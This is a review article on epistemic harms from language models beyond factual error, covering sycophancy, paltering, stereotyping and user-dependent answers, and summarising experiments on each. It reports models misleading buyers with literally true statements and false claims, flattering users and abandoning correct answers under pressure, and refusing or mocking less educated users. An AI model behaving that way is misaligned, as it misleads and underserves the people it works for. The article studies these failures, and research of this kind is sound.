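# Epistemic harms from language models beyond factual error

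## What is an epistemic harm, and how can a true answer cause one?

Large language models are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and use them to write new text. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use to look things up, draft documents and get advice. Public discussion of their faults has centred on false statements. Researchers often call a model's confident false statement a hallucination, and developers advertise new models partly by how rarely they hallucinate. Separate research in philosophy, psychology, computer science and law examines how language models can damage people's knowledge and judgement even when everything they write is true.

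An epistemic harm is damage to what a person or community knows, or to how well they form, check and revise beliefs. A factual error is a false statement, which a checker can identify from the text and the evidence without knowing who read it. Because an epistemic harm happens to readers, and an error is in the text, either can occur without the other. Google's AI-written search summaries once repeated a joke from the satirical website The Onion, that geologists recommend eating at least one small rock a day. The philosopher Joe Slater, in *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up*, grants that a claim so obviously false is unlikely to deceive anyone.

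In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that language models can cause epistemic harm even when their answers are true. A belief can be supported by the believer's understanding of the reasons for it, or by having come from a source that is usually right. Language models can give people a great deal of the second kind of support. Someone who collects correct answers this way holds true beliefs but cannot defend them or notice when they stop applying, and Hila argues that a society that does this at scale ends up producing less understanding. Hila accepts that people must rely on sources such as doctors and encyclopedias, as they always have, and limits the duty to understand to a person's own field of competence. On that view, a patient loses little by trusting a correct diagnosis, but a doctor who can no longer explain one has lost something that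 matters. The argument is conceptual, and experiments are needed to test whether people do lose understanding in this way.

### What training rewards

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first stage, the model processes a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns probabilities to the possible next words (strictly, fragments of words). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal settings to make the actual next word more probable. This produces a program that continues text plausibly.

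Afterwards, preference training adjusts the model towards answers that human raters, or models used in their place, prefer. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. In the most common version, two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point.

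*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives how training changes the frequency of any given feature of a model's answers. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favors higher scores, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If a model endorses a user's mistaken belief in 30% of its answers, and every endorsing answer scores one point more than every correcting answer, training with β set to 1 raises the share of endorsing answers to about 54%. If the scores were equal, the share would stay at 30%. The theorem covers any measurable feature, so the same arithmetic applies to leaving out an awkward qualification.

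It is less clear that raters favour agreement than the usual account suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) ran an automated grader over three collections of human comparisons. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. The margin was often widest where the user was right. On moral and interpersonal claims that the grader marked as invalid, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and slightly negative in Community Alignment, which drew annotators from five countries. How much raters favour agreement depends largely on who they are and what the developer asks them to judge.

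The first stage of training scores how well a predicted word matches the real one. Preference training scores a rater's impression of an answer, usually formed right after reading it. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as computer code that must pass a test, which rewards correctness. Even with an ideal panel of raters, none of these scores would depend on whether the reader ended up with better-founded beliefs or made a good decision.

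*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a chatbot's answers can earn high approval while leading to poor decisions. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after preference training in a simulated shop, where buyers could see only prices and relied on the chatbot for all other information. After training, more than 80% of answers earned the top satisfaction rating. Paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead, rose by 57.8%. It also became more harmful. A paltering answer lowered a measure of how well the purchase served the buyer by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 afterwards, more than an unsupported claim did (0.53). Outright falsehood increased too. When the chatbot had no information about a feature the buyer wanted, it claimed that the product had it in 21% of cases before training and 85% after. The models were small, old by the standards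 of 2026, and tuned by the researchers for immediate satisfaction, so the figures show what such training can do but don't indicate how current chatbots behave.

### Four replies without a false sentence

Suppose a city is considering a cap on rents, and the research on earlier caps is mixed. Some studies found that tenants paid less and moved less often, while others found that landlords took flats off the market. A resident asks a chatbot whether rent caps work. It could answer, "Studies have found that tenants under a rent cap pay less and move less often." That is true, but it omits the finding about landlords. The resident comes away too confident, with no hint that there is other evidence to look for. Liang and colleagues' example of paltering has the same form, a sales pitch that mentions an investment fund's strong past returns and omits its high risks.

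The chatbot could instead reply, "Economics textbooks have taught for decades that rent caps reduce the supply of homes, and generations of students have learned it." Suppose this is also true. The sentence offers no evidence about caps, but it damages the resident's sense that the question is open, and with it the motive to look further. If a hundred thousand residents receive the same sentence, the city also loses some of the disagreement that might help it discover that the textbooks were wrong.

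Advice about other people can cause a different harm. Suppose a user writes that a colleague has missed two deadlines and asks whether to confront them. The chatbot replies, "Your frustration is understandable, and you have every right to raise this." The reply contains no false statement, but the chatbot has heard only one side of the story. A sensible friend would have asked whether the colleague was waiting for something. Without that question, the user may become more confident in their account of events without any new evidence and without having checked it.

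If the user mentions that the colleague is sixty-two, the reply might be, "Older workers report more difficulty with new software, on average." Even if surveys support this, the average does little to explain why this person missed these deadlines, and it distracts the user from the questions that would settle the matter. The colleague, who is not there to answer, may be harmed as a result. Slater borrows a similar point from the philosopher Georgi Gardiner, that a person with accurate figures on crimes by immigrants can still reason badly by dwelling on them and ignoring crimes by everyone else.

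Better fact-checking could catch some of the falsehoods these replies imply. A checker who asked what a typical reader would conclude could mark both rent-cap answers as misleading. This works less well for the colleague, because there is no answer key for whether to confront someone. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025), a critique of European regulation by legal scholars, describes a blind spot around answers that are "not inaccurate" but still steer the reader through framing, emphasis or tone. People also find it hard to say when an answer misleads. When Liang and colleagues asked human participants to label misleading or empty language, the participants' agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

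### The kinds of harm

Six kinds of harm recur in the research:

- Stereotyping. A stereotype is a generalisation about a social group applied to its members, whether false, exaggerated or true only on average. Models can repeat stereotypes and may strengthen them in readers.
- Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user beyond what the evidence warrants. In long conversations it may help to entrench delusions.
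- Loss of skill through cognitive offloading, which means handing part of a mental task to an outside aid.
- Over-trust, or relying on a system more than its reliability justifies.
- Shifts of opinion that come from the selection and framing of true statements.
- Homogenisation, a fall in the variety of ideas, styles or viewpoints across a group of people or texts. It can shade into what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls epistemic injustice, the wronging of people as knowers.

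Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) classify epistemic harms differently in *AI Epistemic Risks*, using three mechanisms: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops between people and AI systems. They treat sycophancy as a form of persuasion. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) adds the concern that AI systems will learn from material written by other AI systems, causing distortions to compound.

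Li, Yi and Chen sort hallucinations into seven categories by what is wrong with the text. Some are familiar, such as invented facts and sources. Others include sycophancy, oversimplification and "consensus illusion", where a narrow answer gives a false impression that everyone agrees. Slater instead classifies by consequence and lists three worries: harmful utterances, sameness of thought, and entrenched false beliefs.

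Slater's example of John Stuart Mill fits both schemes. Chatbots tend to state that Mill thought everyone should do whatever has the best consequences. Scholars dispute this, since Mill also wrote that some good acts go beyond duty. Even if the standard reading is right, Slater argues, a researcher who takes it as plain fact will not explore the alternatives. Slater's worry about entrenched beliefs is closer to ordinary inaccuracy. ChatGPT insisted that "Beam us up, Scotty" occurs nowhere in Star Trek, but it occurs in the animated series. A model may pick up such a mistake from its sources, and better accuracy would fix it. Neither scheme lists the reader's loss of skill separately, perhaps because both begin with what the chatbot writes.

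Sycophancy is a hallucination only in a broad sense of the word. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that the term should be reserved for confident incorrectness, which would exclude the sympathetic reply about the colleague. Only 35% of the 91 conference papers they audited defined it that way. Li and colleagues use the term more broadly because they want regulators to look beyond false statements. Their "accuracy paradox" is the claim that pursuing accuracy too narrowly can hide or worsen other harms. But with the broader usage, a reader who sees a developer report fewer hallucinations may assume that flattery has fallen too, when the test counted only wrong answers.

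### Three kinds of evidence

Claims about these harms rest on very different kinds of evidence. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) distinguishes tests of a system's capabilities, studies of people interacting with it, and assessments of its effect on society.

Tests of what models write are the cheapest and most plentiful. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit undue agreement from a chatbot and had another model grade the replies. The grader matched the majority view of human labellers on 92% of a sample, so it measures something real about the text. But the users were synthetic, so the test could not measure any effect on people's beliefs. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a review of how researchers handle disagreement among human labellers, describes tests of this kind as early indicators of harm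 that cannot establish it alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the wider problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

Experiments on people come closer. Researchers randomly assign participants to use a chatbot or not, then measure what they believe, decide or can do. Because the assignment is random, a difference between large groups probably comes from the chatbot. But most of these experiments are short, and participants with one artificial task and no stake in the result may behave differently from people with a real problem.

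The most direct evidence about harms like homogenisation comes from data on whole communities, such as the range of topics in a scientific field before and after its members started using chatbots. These data are also the hardest to interpret, because many other things change over the same years. But some harms can't be detected by examining people one at a time. Slater cites a study in which access to ChatGPT made individual users more creative on average but reduced the diversity of the ideas they produced as a group.

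### Compared with what, and by how much

What an experiment shows depends on its comparison group. In the case of the user with the late colleague, a no-AI control, a group that does the same task without a language model, shows whether people judge such disputes worse with a chatbot than alone. A group with a more critical chatbot shows the effect of the flattery, but not whether either chatbot is better than none. A group that asks a human adviser shows whether the problem is specific to machines, since friends flatter too. In the simulated shop, Liang and colleagues compared a model before and after preference training. This comparison isolates the effect of the training, but it cannot show that buyers would have done better without a chatbot. Buyers who saw only prices might well have done worse.

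Researchers often report the size of a difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. If a reasoning test has a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 3 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of that size moves a person from the middle of the comparison group to about the 42nd percentile. A randomly chosen person from the harmed group would still outscore a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 44% of the time.

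By convention that is a small effect, and few people would notice it in themselves, but it matters more at the extremes. If 5% of people fall below some threshold for poor judgement, a decline of 0.2 standard deviations across the whole population raises that share to about 7.4%, an increase of nearly half. This calculation assumes that the effect lasts and reaches everyone equally, which a single laboratory session cannot show.

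## Do language models strengthen stereotypes in the people who use them?

A chatbot repeats a stereotype if it answers a question about a sixty-two-year-old colleague by mentioning that older workers have trouble with new software. It strengthens the stereotype only if the reader believes it more afterwards. Researchers have studied chatbots' text much more than its effect on readers, so there is stronger evidence that chatbots repeat stereotypes, and little evidence about whether this changes what readers believe.

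### What models write about groups

Stories can reveal stereotypes that fact-checking would miss, because an invented character cannot be a factual error. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 recent models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as a high income, and a situation, such as a job interview, and left the rest to the model. Three other language models read each story and recorded the character's remaining traits. The researchers kept a pair of traits if the second was at least twice as common in stories with the first as in all of that model's stories, and if chance was an unlikely explanation. This produced 1,580 pairs, most of them harmless, such as old age and retirement.

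To decide which pairs were harmful, the researchers recruited 247 people in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and showed each of them 50 pairs. Participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype, and said whether the pattern was common in real life. About eight people rated each pair, and it counted as harmful if the median rating was 4 or more. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful pairs, which made up 15% of the total, and more capable models did no better. For example, Jewish characters worked in finance unusually often in the stories of 12 models, and non-binary characters in the arts in those of all 23.

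The study compares a model's stories with one another, not with a real population, so it cannot show whether models exaggerate. The count of harmful pairs also depends on the raters, who were about 90% White and all lived in one country. They may have missed stereotypes that matter elsewhere, a real limitation because roughly half of the harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages.

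In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the profiles of real survey respondents, including their age, sex, race, education and politics, and asked the models to answer as those people would. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in answers each trait explained among the real respondents and among the simulated ones.

To illustrate "variation explained", suppose two liberals answer a question with 1 and 4 on a five-point scale, and two conservatives answer 2 and 5. The average is 3, and the squared distances from it are 4, 1, 1 and 4, which add up to 10. If we replace each answer with the average for that person's group, 2.5 for the liberals and 3.5 for the conservatives, the squared distances from 3 add up to 1. Politics therefore explains 1/10, or 10%, of the variation. If the liberals had answered 1 and 2 and the conservatives 4 and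 5, politics would have explained 90%.

In the US General Social Survey, political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles. In the models' answers, they explain 60 to 69%. If two groups of equal size gave answers that followed bell curves, and group membership explained 10% of the variation, a randomly chosen member of the more traditional group would give a more traditional answer than a randomly chosen member of the other group about 68% of the time. If group membership explained 65%, this would happen about 97% of the time. The exaggeration was larger for confidence in banks, where political views explained 1.5% of the variation among people and as much as 67% in one model's answers.

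These are extreme cases. On the typical question in the US survey, a model's figure exceeded the human one by about 3 to 10 percentage points. But the models' figures were consistently higher across both families, and the same pattern appeared in a second survey covering 63 countries. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest.

The four-person example also shows why this kind of error is easy to miss. Both versions contain the same four answers, so anyone who looked only at the overall results would see no difference. When Chen and colleagues asked the models for the probability of each answer, the overall mix for the US survey was close to the real one. But a company that used the simulated respondents to find the group that liked an idea most would still have picked the wrong group at least half the time. The study gave the models only a short demographic profile and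 instructions to play the part. A chatbot answering an ordinary question may rely less on group membership.

### Bias that survives training against open prejudice

Developers train models not to express open prejudice, and on direct tests this has largely worked. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on BBQ, a question-answering test of whether a model relies on stereotypes. But all 23 models tested in StereoTales produced harmful associations when their responses were open-ended.

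Researchers first documented this gap in older models. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed models the same kinds of remarks in African American English and in Standard American English and asked what the speaker was like. The newer models in the study chose mostly favourable adjectives when a question explicitly mentioned Black people, but strongly negative ones when dialect was the only clue. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials.

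Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues found something similar in *PNAS* in 2025 by adapting a psychological test of implicit associations. They asked models to pair words with names or groups, and to make small choices such as which of two people should lead a team. Models that rejected stereotypes when asked about them directly still paired words and chose people in stereotypical ways.

Recent retests, though narrower than the original work, suggest that prejudice about dialect persists. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) used only three models and 15 pairs of sentences. Given African American English, the models, especially Claude Haiku and Llama 3.2, inferred that the speaker had little formal education and came from a lower social class. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*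 (2026) examined a variety of Dutch that developed among young people from many ethnic backgrounds. Most models' ratings followed stereotypes, most strongly on social class, where the gap between the two varieties of Dutch compared was usually more than 40 points, but one model's ratings leaned about 10 points the other way.

Preference training offers a plausible explanation. A rater comparing two answers can easily reject an insult but has no reason to object to a story about a Jewish banker, since some bankers are Jewish. The stereotype becomes visible only across thousands of stories, so training that scores one answer at a time would remove open prejudice and leave the associations behind.

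Asking models to check themselves helps only partly. When the models in StereoTales rated the same pairs as the human panel, their ratings broadly agreed with the panel's, with a correlation of 0.62. But the models rated stereotypes about education, income, age and religion as less harmful than people did, and education and income were among the traits that produced the most harmful pairs. Instructions had a modest effect. Models wrote fewer harmful associations when the prompt forbade stereotypical portrayals, but not when it encouraged diverse and inclusive characters.

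### Replies that change with the user

A model can also apply a stereotype to the person it is talking to. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 all gave fewer correct answers to users with little education and to non-native speakers of English. The differences on science questions were smaller, and for GPT-4 they could have been due to chance.

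Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography. The researchers judged about 44% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. In other cases, Claude told users that a question seemed too far from their life experience, although it answered the same question correctly for others. Such refusals can leave one group less informed than another even though they contain no false statements.

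The biographies were artificial and somewhat exaggerated, as the researchers acknowledge, and the models are now old. Later studies have mostly found smaller effects, which depend on how a model learns who the user is:

- *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B that the user belonged to one of 18 groups. Its accuracy on the same questions varied by up to 3.8%.
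- *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found significant differences between groups in 20 of 24 tests when users stated their identity in the message, but in only 1 of 24 when the model's background instructions contained nothing but a name.
- *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested chatbots that store facts about a user between conversations. Its authors expected a note that the user had left school at 15, had a low income, had dyslexia or spoke English as a second language to make some models leave out important information much more often. The largest increase was 8 percentage points, and most were indistinguishable from zero.

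Poole-Dayan and colleagues had warned that memory features could spread the problem to ordinary conversations, and the last of these results is reassuring on that point. In the newer study, a long stored record did far more damage than a note about identity, raising the share of Gemini's answers with missing information from 16% to 40%.

Some differences in the answers users get are justified. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) asked six models for advice on giving up smoking. All six mentioned prescription medicines 32 to 67 percentage points less often to teenagers than to adults, and part of that gap is good medical practice. Five of the six also gave fewer facts to users who said they were experts than to novices, the reverse of what Poole-Dayan and colleagues found for education. The models may be leaving out basics that an expert would be expected to know, which may or may not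 be sensible.

Helpful adjustment is hardest to distinguish from stereotyping in personal advice. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, collected 345,000 replies from six models to questions such as whether to join colleagues for a drink after a tiring day. Half of the comparisons between users who said they were autistic and users who did not showed a significant difference. When the user mentioned autism, the models were about 2.4 times as likely to recommend turning down a social invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so 74% of the time, compared with 16% when the user did not mention autism. Models also tended to advise autistic users against going on dates, confronting people and trying new things.

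The researchers checked whether the models were simply treating autistic users as introverts. They put the same questions to the models with statements such as "I am introverted" or its opposite, and compared the changes in advice. The two patterns matched only loosely, so stereotypes explain only some of the change. The researchers also showed examples to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about them. One valued cautious advice because it might prevent burnout. Another said, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." A user who followed such advice for years might have fewer chances to discover that they enjoyed parties, but nobody in the study acted on the advice, so its effect on people's choices remains unknown.

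### Do people take the bias over?

The best evidence that biased advice changes what people do comes from hiring. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analysed the choices of 528 people in the US who screened CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The four qualified candidates had equally strong work histories. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose more people from one group than the other.

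Participants did the first round without AI. In the remaining three, they saw recommendations that favoured neither group, leaned towards one, or backed only one group's candidates. The recommendations were simulated, but the researchers based the size of the lean on how three real language models ranked the CVs.

For well-paid jobs, participants favoured White candidates 49% of the time, both without AI and with balanced recommendations. When the recommendations favoured White candidates to a realistic degree, the figure rose to 75%, almost exactly the rate at which the system recommended them. When the system recommended only White candidates, it was 90%. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor were influenced by them. Taking a test of their unconscious associations beforehand seemed to make participants choose against stereotype somewhat more often, but none of the individual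 comparisons was statistically significant.

This is strong evidence that the recommendations changed people's decisions, but much weaker evidence that they changed people's beliefs. When the system backed only candidates who were not White, participants favoured White candidates 9% of the time. They followed recommendations that contradicted a stereotype about as readily as ones that matched it, which looks more like deference to a tool than a change of mind about a group. Participants also lost little by deferring, since all four serious candidates were equally good. They always had the recommendations in front of them, and the experiment, which took about 25 minutes, did not test whether the recommendations would affect later choices they made on their own.

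Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, designed experiments that separate copying from learning. In one of them, people glanced at 12 faces and said whether the group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on those answers said "sad" 65% of the time. When the data are noisy, a program can improve its predictions by relying on any small bias they contain.

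New participants then did the task alongside the program. On each trial they gave their answer before seeing the program's, so they could not copy it. Their rate of "sad" answers rose from 50% at the start to 61% in the last block of trials. A comparison group who saw other people's answers showed no significant change. Participants learned less of the program's bias when the researchers told them it was a human, so part of the effect came from how the program was labeled.

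The experiment closest to social stereotypes used pictures. Participants saw six faces, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at images of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, a program that turns written descriptions into pictures. The manager was a White man in 85% of those images. Afterward, the share of choices that went to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the groups was 0.46 standard deviations, more than twice the size of the small effect described in the previous section. But the experiment involved only 100 people, and the researchers measured the change immediately and say it is an open question whether it lasts.

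These results make it plausible that language models strengthen stereotypes, but they do not establish it. Wilson and colleagues measured choices people made while advice was on the screen, and Glickman and Sharot used images and simpler programs. For a direct test, researchers could have people read a model's ordinary answers or stories and, some weeks later, ask them what they believe about the groups involved. They would also need a comparison group who read similar material written by people, since novels and newspapers contain stereotypes too.

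The same mechanism might also weaken a stereotype, if a model described a group more accurately than its user's existing beliefs did. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants estimated what share of moving dots were going right. Those who worked with an accurate program became more accurate, by about as much as those who worked with a biased one became more biased. Participants noticed the accurate program's influence more than the biased one's.

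### Generalisations that are true on average

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* that even a true generalisation can do harm if people pick it up from a model, because repeatedly linking a trait to a group reinforces the existing social order. They worked with 20 people who had faced prejudice for attending regional universities in South Korea. Some students who could have entered a more prestigious university choose a regional one for family or financial reasons. If employers keep hearing that regional graduates are weaker on average, they may interview fewer of them. Fewer will then gain experience, which could help to keep the generalisation true.

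A simpler objection is that a pattern across a group can be a poor guide to individuals. If a trait explains 10% of the variation in an attitude, the pattern is real and useful to a pollster. But in the two-group example above, anyone who used the trait to guess which of two people held the more traditional view would be wrong about a third of the time. One autistic participant interviewed by Wohn and colleagues complained that the advice "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody."

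The reply is that suppressing true generalisations misinforms people. A chatbot that avoided mentioning differences between groups could not report a pay gap or explain why doctors screen some people earlier for a disease. It would also give teenagers and adults the same advice about medicines. Wohn and colleagues accept a version of this point. They argue that users mention autism because they expect it to matter, so a model that ignored it would seem odd or even dismissive. Some of their participants also thought the stereotypes were partly right.

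That reply holds only where the generalisation is accurate, and models often get the averages wrong. If politics explains 10% of an attitude in real life but 65% in a model's answers, correcting the bias makes the output more accurate, regardless of the claim in US politics that such corrections make outputs untruthful.

Models can also invent differences between groups. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, 2026) asked people what they saw in abstract art and inkblots. They then asked other people, and two small models, to predict what various groups would see, such as Republicans and Democrats or introverts and extroverts. To measure how much the groups' answers differed, they had a language model guess from the words alone which of two groups the answers came from. It was right 46 to 60% of the time with people's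 real answers, which is close to chance, and 57 to 79% of the time with people's predictions, so people exaggerate the differences too. With the models' predictions, it was right 71 to nearly 100% of the time, and the differences they described bore little relation to the real ones. Further training on real people's answers did not solve the problem.

Whether a model should rely on an accurate generalisation depends largely on whether it has more specific information about the person. Some of the autistic participants suggested telling a chatbot about particular traits and needs instead of giving it a diagnosis. In that study, stating a trait directly changed the models' advice in 89% of the comparisons, while mentioning autism changed it in 50%.

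## Does a chatbot that agrees with its users distort their judgement?

Chatbots can adapt to what their users believe, and many researchers worry that this sycophancy makes people surer of mistakes they might otherwise have caught. Experiments show that chatbots agree too readily, and that people who hear more agreement hold more firmly to their own side. They do not show that people judge worse with an ordinary chatbot than with none, and one large study that compared the two found signs that people judge better with the chatbot.

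### Where the agreement comes from

Preference training can make a model sycophantic without any developer intending it. Raters cannot always check an answer, and one that matches their view is likely to look right to them. If they pick agreeable answers slightly more often, training makes such answers more common. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training on users' preferences.

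Even a mild preference for agreement among raters can produce a very agreeable model if the model is trained hard on it. Suppose the agreeable answer wins 55% of comparisons and loses 45%, a margin close to the largest overall one that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured. In the usual scoring model, this is a lead of only 0.2 points. If a model endorses a user's mistake in 30% of its answers before training, Shapira and colleagues' formula predicts 34% after training when β, which represents how hard the model is trained, is 1, and 54% when β is 5.

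Other causes may contribute to a chatbot's agreement with its users. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, suggest that a model may treat a request for help with an idea as a request to confirm it. It may also favour examples that fit the user's view because its original training rewarded text that follows smoothly from what came before.

Researchers first measured sycophancy by testing whether a model accepted a user's false claim, or dropped a correct answer when the user objected. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, widened the definition to cover approval of the user's actions and self-image. If a user writes that they may have done something wrong and the chatbot answers, "You did what's right for you," the chatbot contradicts the user's words but still takes their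 side.

One of these forms of sycophancy can increase without the others increasing. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions, and with instructions to be objective, gently agreeable or strongly agreeable. In one test they asked plain knowledge questions, and in another the user kept pressing for a wrong answer.

| Share of cases in which the model… | Objective | Default | Gently agreeable | Strongly agreeable |
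|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepted the user's framing of a situation | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| cleared both parties to the same conflict of blame | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| judged work more favourably once the user said they liked it | 65% | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| answered plain knowledge questions correctly | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| had the correct answer after pressure from the user | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |

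The default model was swayed as easily as the strongly agreeable one when a user liked a piece of work, but it was much closer to the objective one when it was given both sides of a conflict. Scores on the plain questions barely changed, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the sharp drop under pressure.

### How agreement could mislead a careful reasoner

Batista and Griffiths argue that sycophancy can mislead even a person who reasons perfectly from the evidence they see. Suppose a user is trying to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The true rule is that all three numbers are even. The user is 60% sure that the numbers must also go up in twos, and gives the true rule the other 40%. Suppose, for simplicity, that 100 sets of three numbers fit the true rule and only ten of them fit the user's guess.

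The user mentions the guess and asks for another example, and an agreeable chatbot offers 8, 10, 12. If the chatbot had picked at random from the sets that obey the rule, this set would have had a one in ten chance of coming up under the guessed rule and a one in a hundred chance under the true one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, therefore multiplies the user's odds by ten, from 60:40 to 600:40, which makes the user 94% sure of the guess. A second agreeable example takes the odds to 6,000:40, and the user is then more than 99% sure of a wrong rule.

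The user mistakenly treats the examples as independent evidence. The chatbot chose 8, 10, 12 because it fitted the guess, and would have chosen it whichever rule was true, so the user should have stayed at 60%. A chatbot that picked at random from the 100 sets would have had a 90% chance of offering one that did not go up in twos, such as 2, 8, 14, which alone would have refuted the guess.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that conversations like this do not change a population's average belief. Imagine 100 users with the beliefs described above, of whom 60 put forward the wrong guess and 40 the true rule. All 60 see an example that fits their guess, and become 94% sure of it. The other 40 see random sets of even numbers. For about 36 of them, the set rules out the wrong guess, while the remaining four see a set that happens to go up in twos and also become 94% sure of the wrong guess. The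 average belief in the wrong guess is then 64% of 94%, which is 60% again. If all 100 had seen random examples, it would have fallen to about 9%.

The proof requires the user to be unaware that the chatbot is choosing examples to please them, but it doesn't require wishful thinking. A user who expected this would give the examples less weight, or none if they were certain of it. How far the argument applies to real conversations depends largely on how much people discount a chatbot's agreement.

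### The number game with real players

Batista and Griffiths tested 557 people with a version of this game. Each participant saw the numbers 2, 4, 6, proposed a rule, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then received another set of numbers from a chatbot built on GPT-5.1. After three rounds, 5.9% of those with the default chatbot had found the true rule, compared with 29.5% of those whose chatbot took its examples from a prepared list of random even numbers. Participants whose chatbot was told to offer examples that fitted their guess did about as badly as those with the default one, at 8.4%.

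Confidence rose by about 5 points with the default chatbot and fell by 57 with random examples. About 70% of the group given random examples still had the wrong rule at the end, so their drop in confidence was mostly appropriate. They had at least noticed that something was wrong. Praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples. When the chatbot had instructions to flatter participants but none about which numbers to offer, 11.8% found the rule.

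Uneven drop-out makes the confidence figures less reliable. About 16% of the random-example group never gave a final rating, compared with 2% of the group whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. Drop-out is unlikely to explain the difference in discovery rates. Even if a fifth of the random-example group had quit and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would still have been about 24%.

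A more important limitation is that the experiment had no control group without AI. Every group received its examples from a chatbot, so the experiment shows that the default chatbot's examples were much less useful than random ones, but not that people would have done better alone. In the psychologist Peter Wason's original 1960 version of the game, participants overwhelmingly tested sets that fitted their own guesses, so people without a chatbot might have misled themselves just as thoroughly. The game was also abstract, had no stakes, and typically took about five minutes.

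### Advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues studied a more familiar situation, asking for advice about a conflict with another person. They first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was about 48 percentage points higher.

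Meng objected to the comparison between chatbots and people. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), a Simanaitis Says blog post about the exchange, quotes Meng's argument that online comments and expert replies may not reflect how people treat each other in real life, where they flatter too. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), Cheng and colleagues answered that they chose judges with no stake in the conflict because many users expect a chatbot to be neutral. The results also held when they used the judgements of paid online workers. They left open whether a friend or relative would side with the user as often as a chatbot does. The objection weakens the claim that chatbots flatter more than people do, but it does not affect the team's experiments, which compared one chatbot reply with another.

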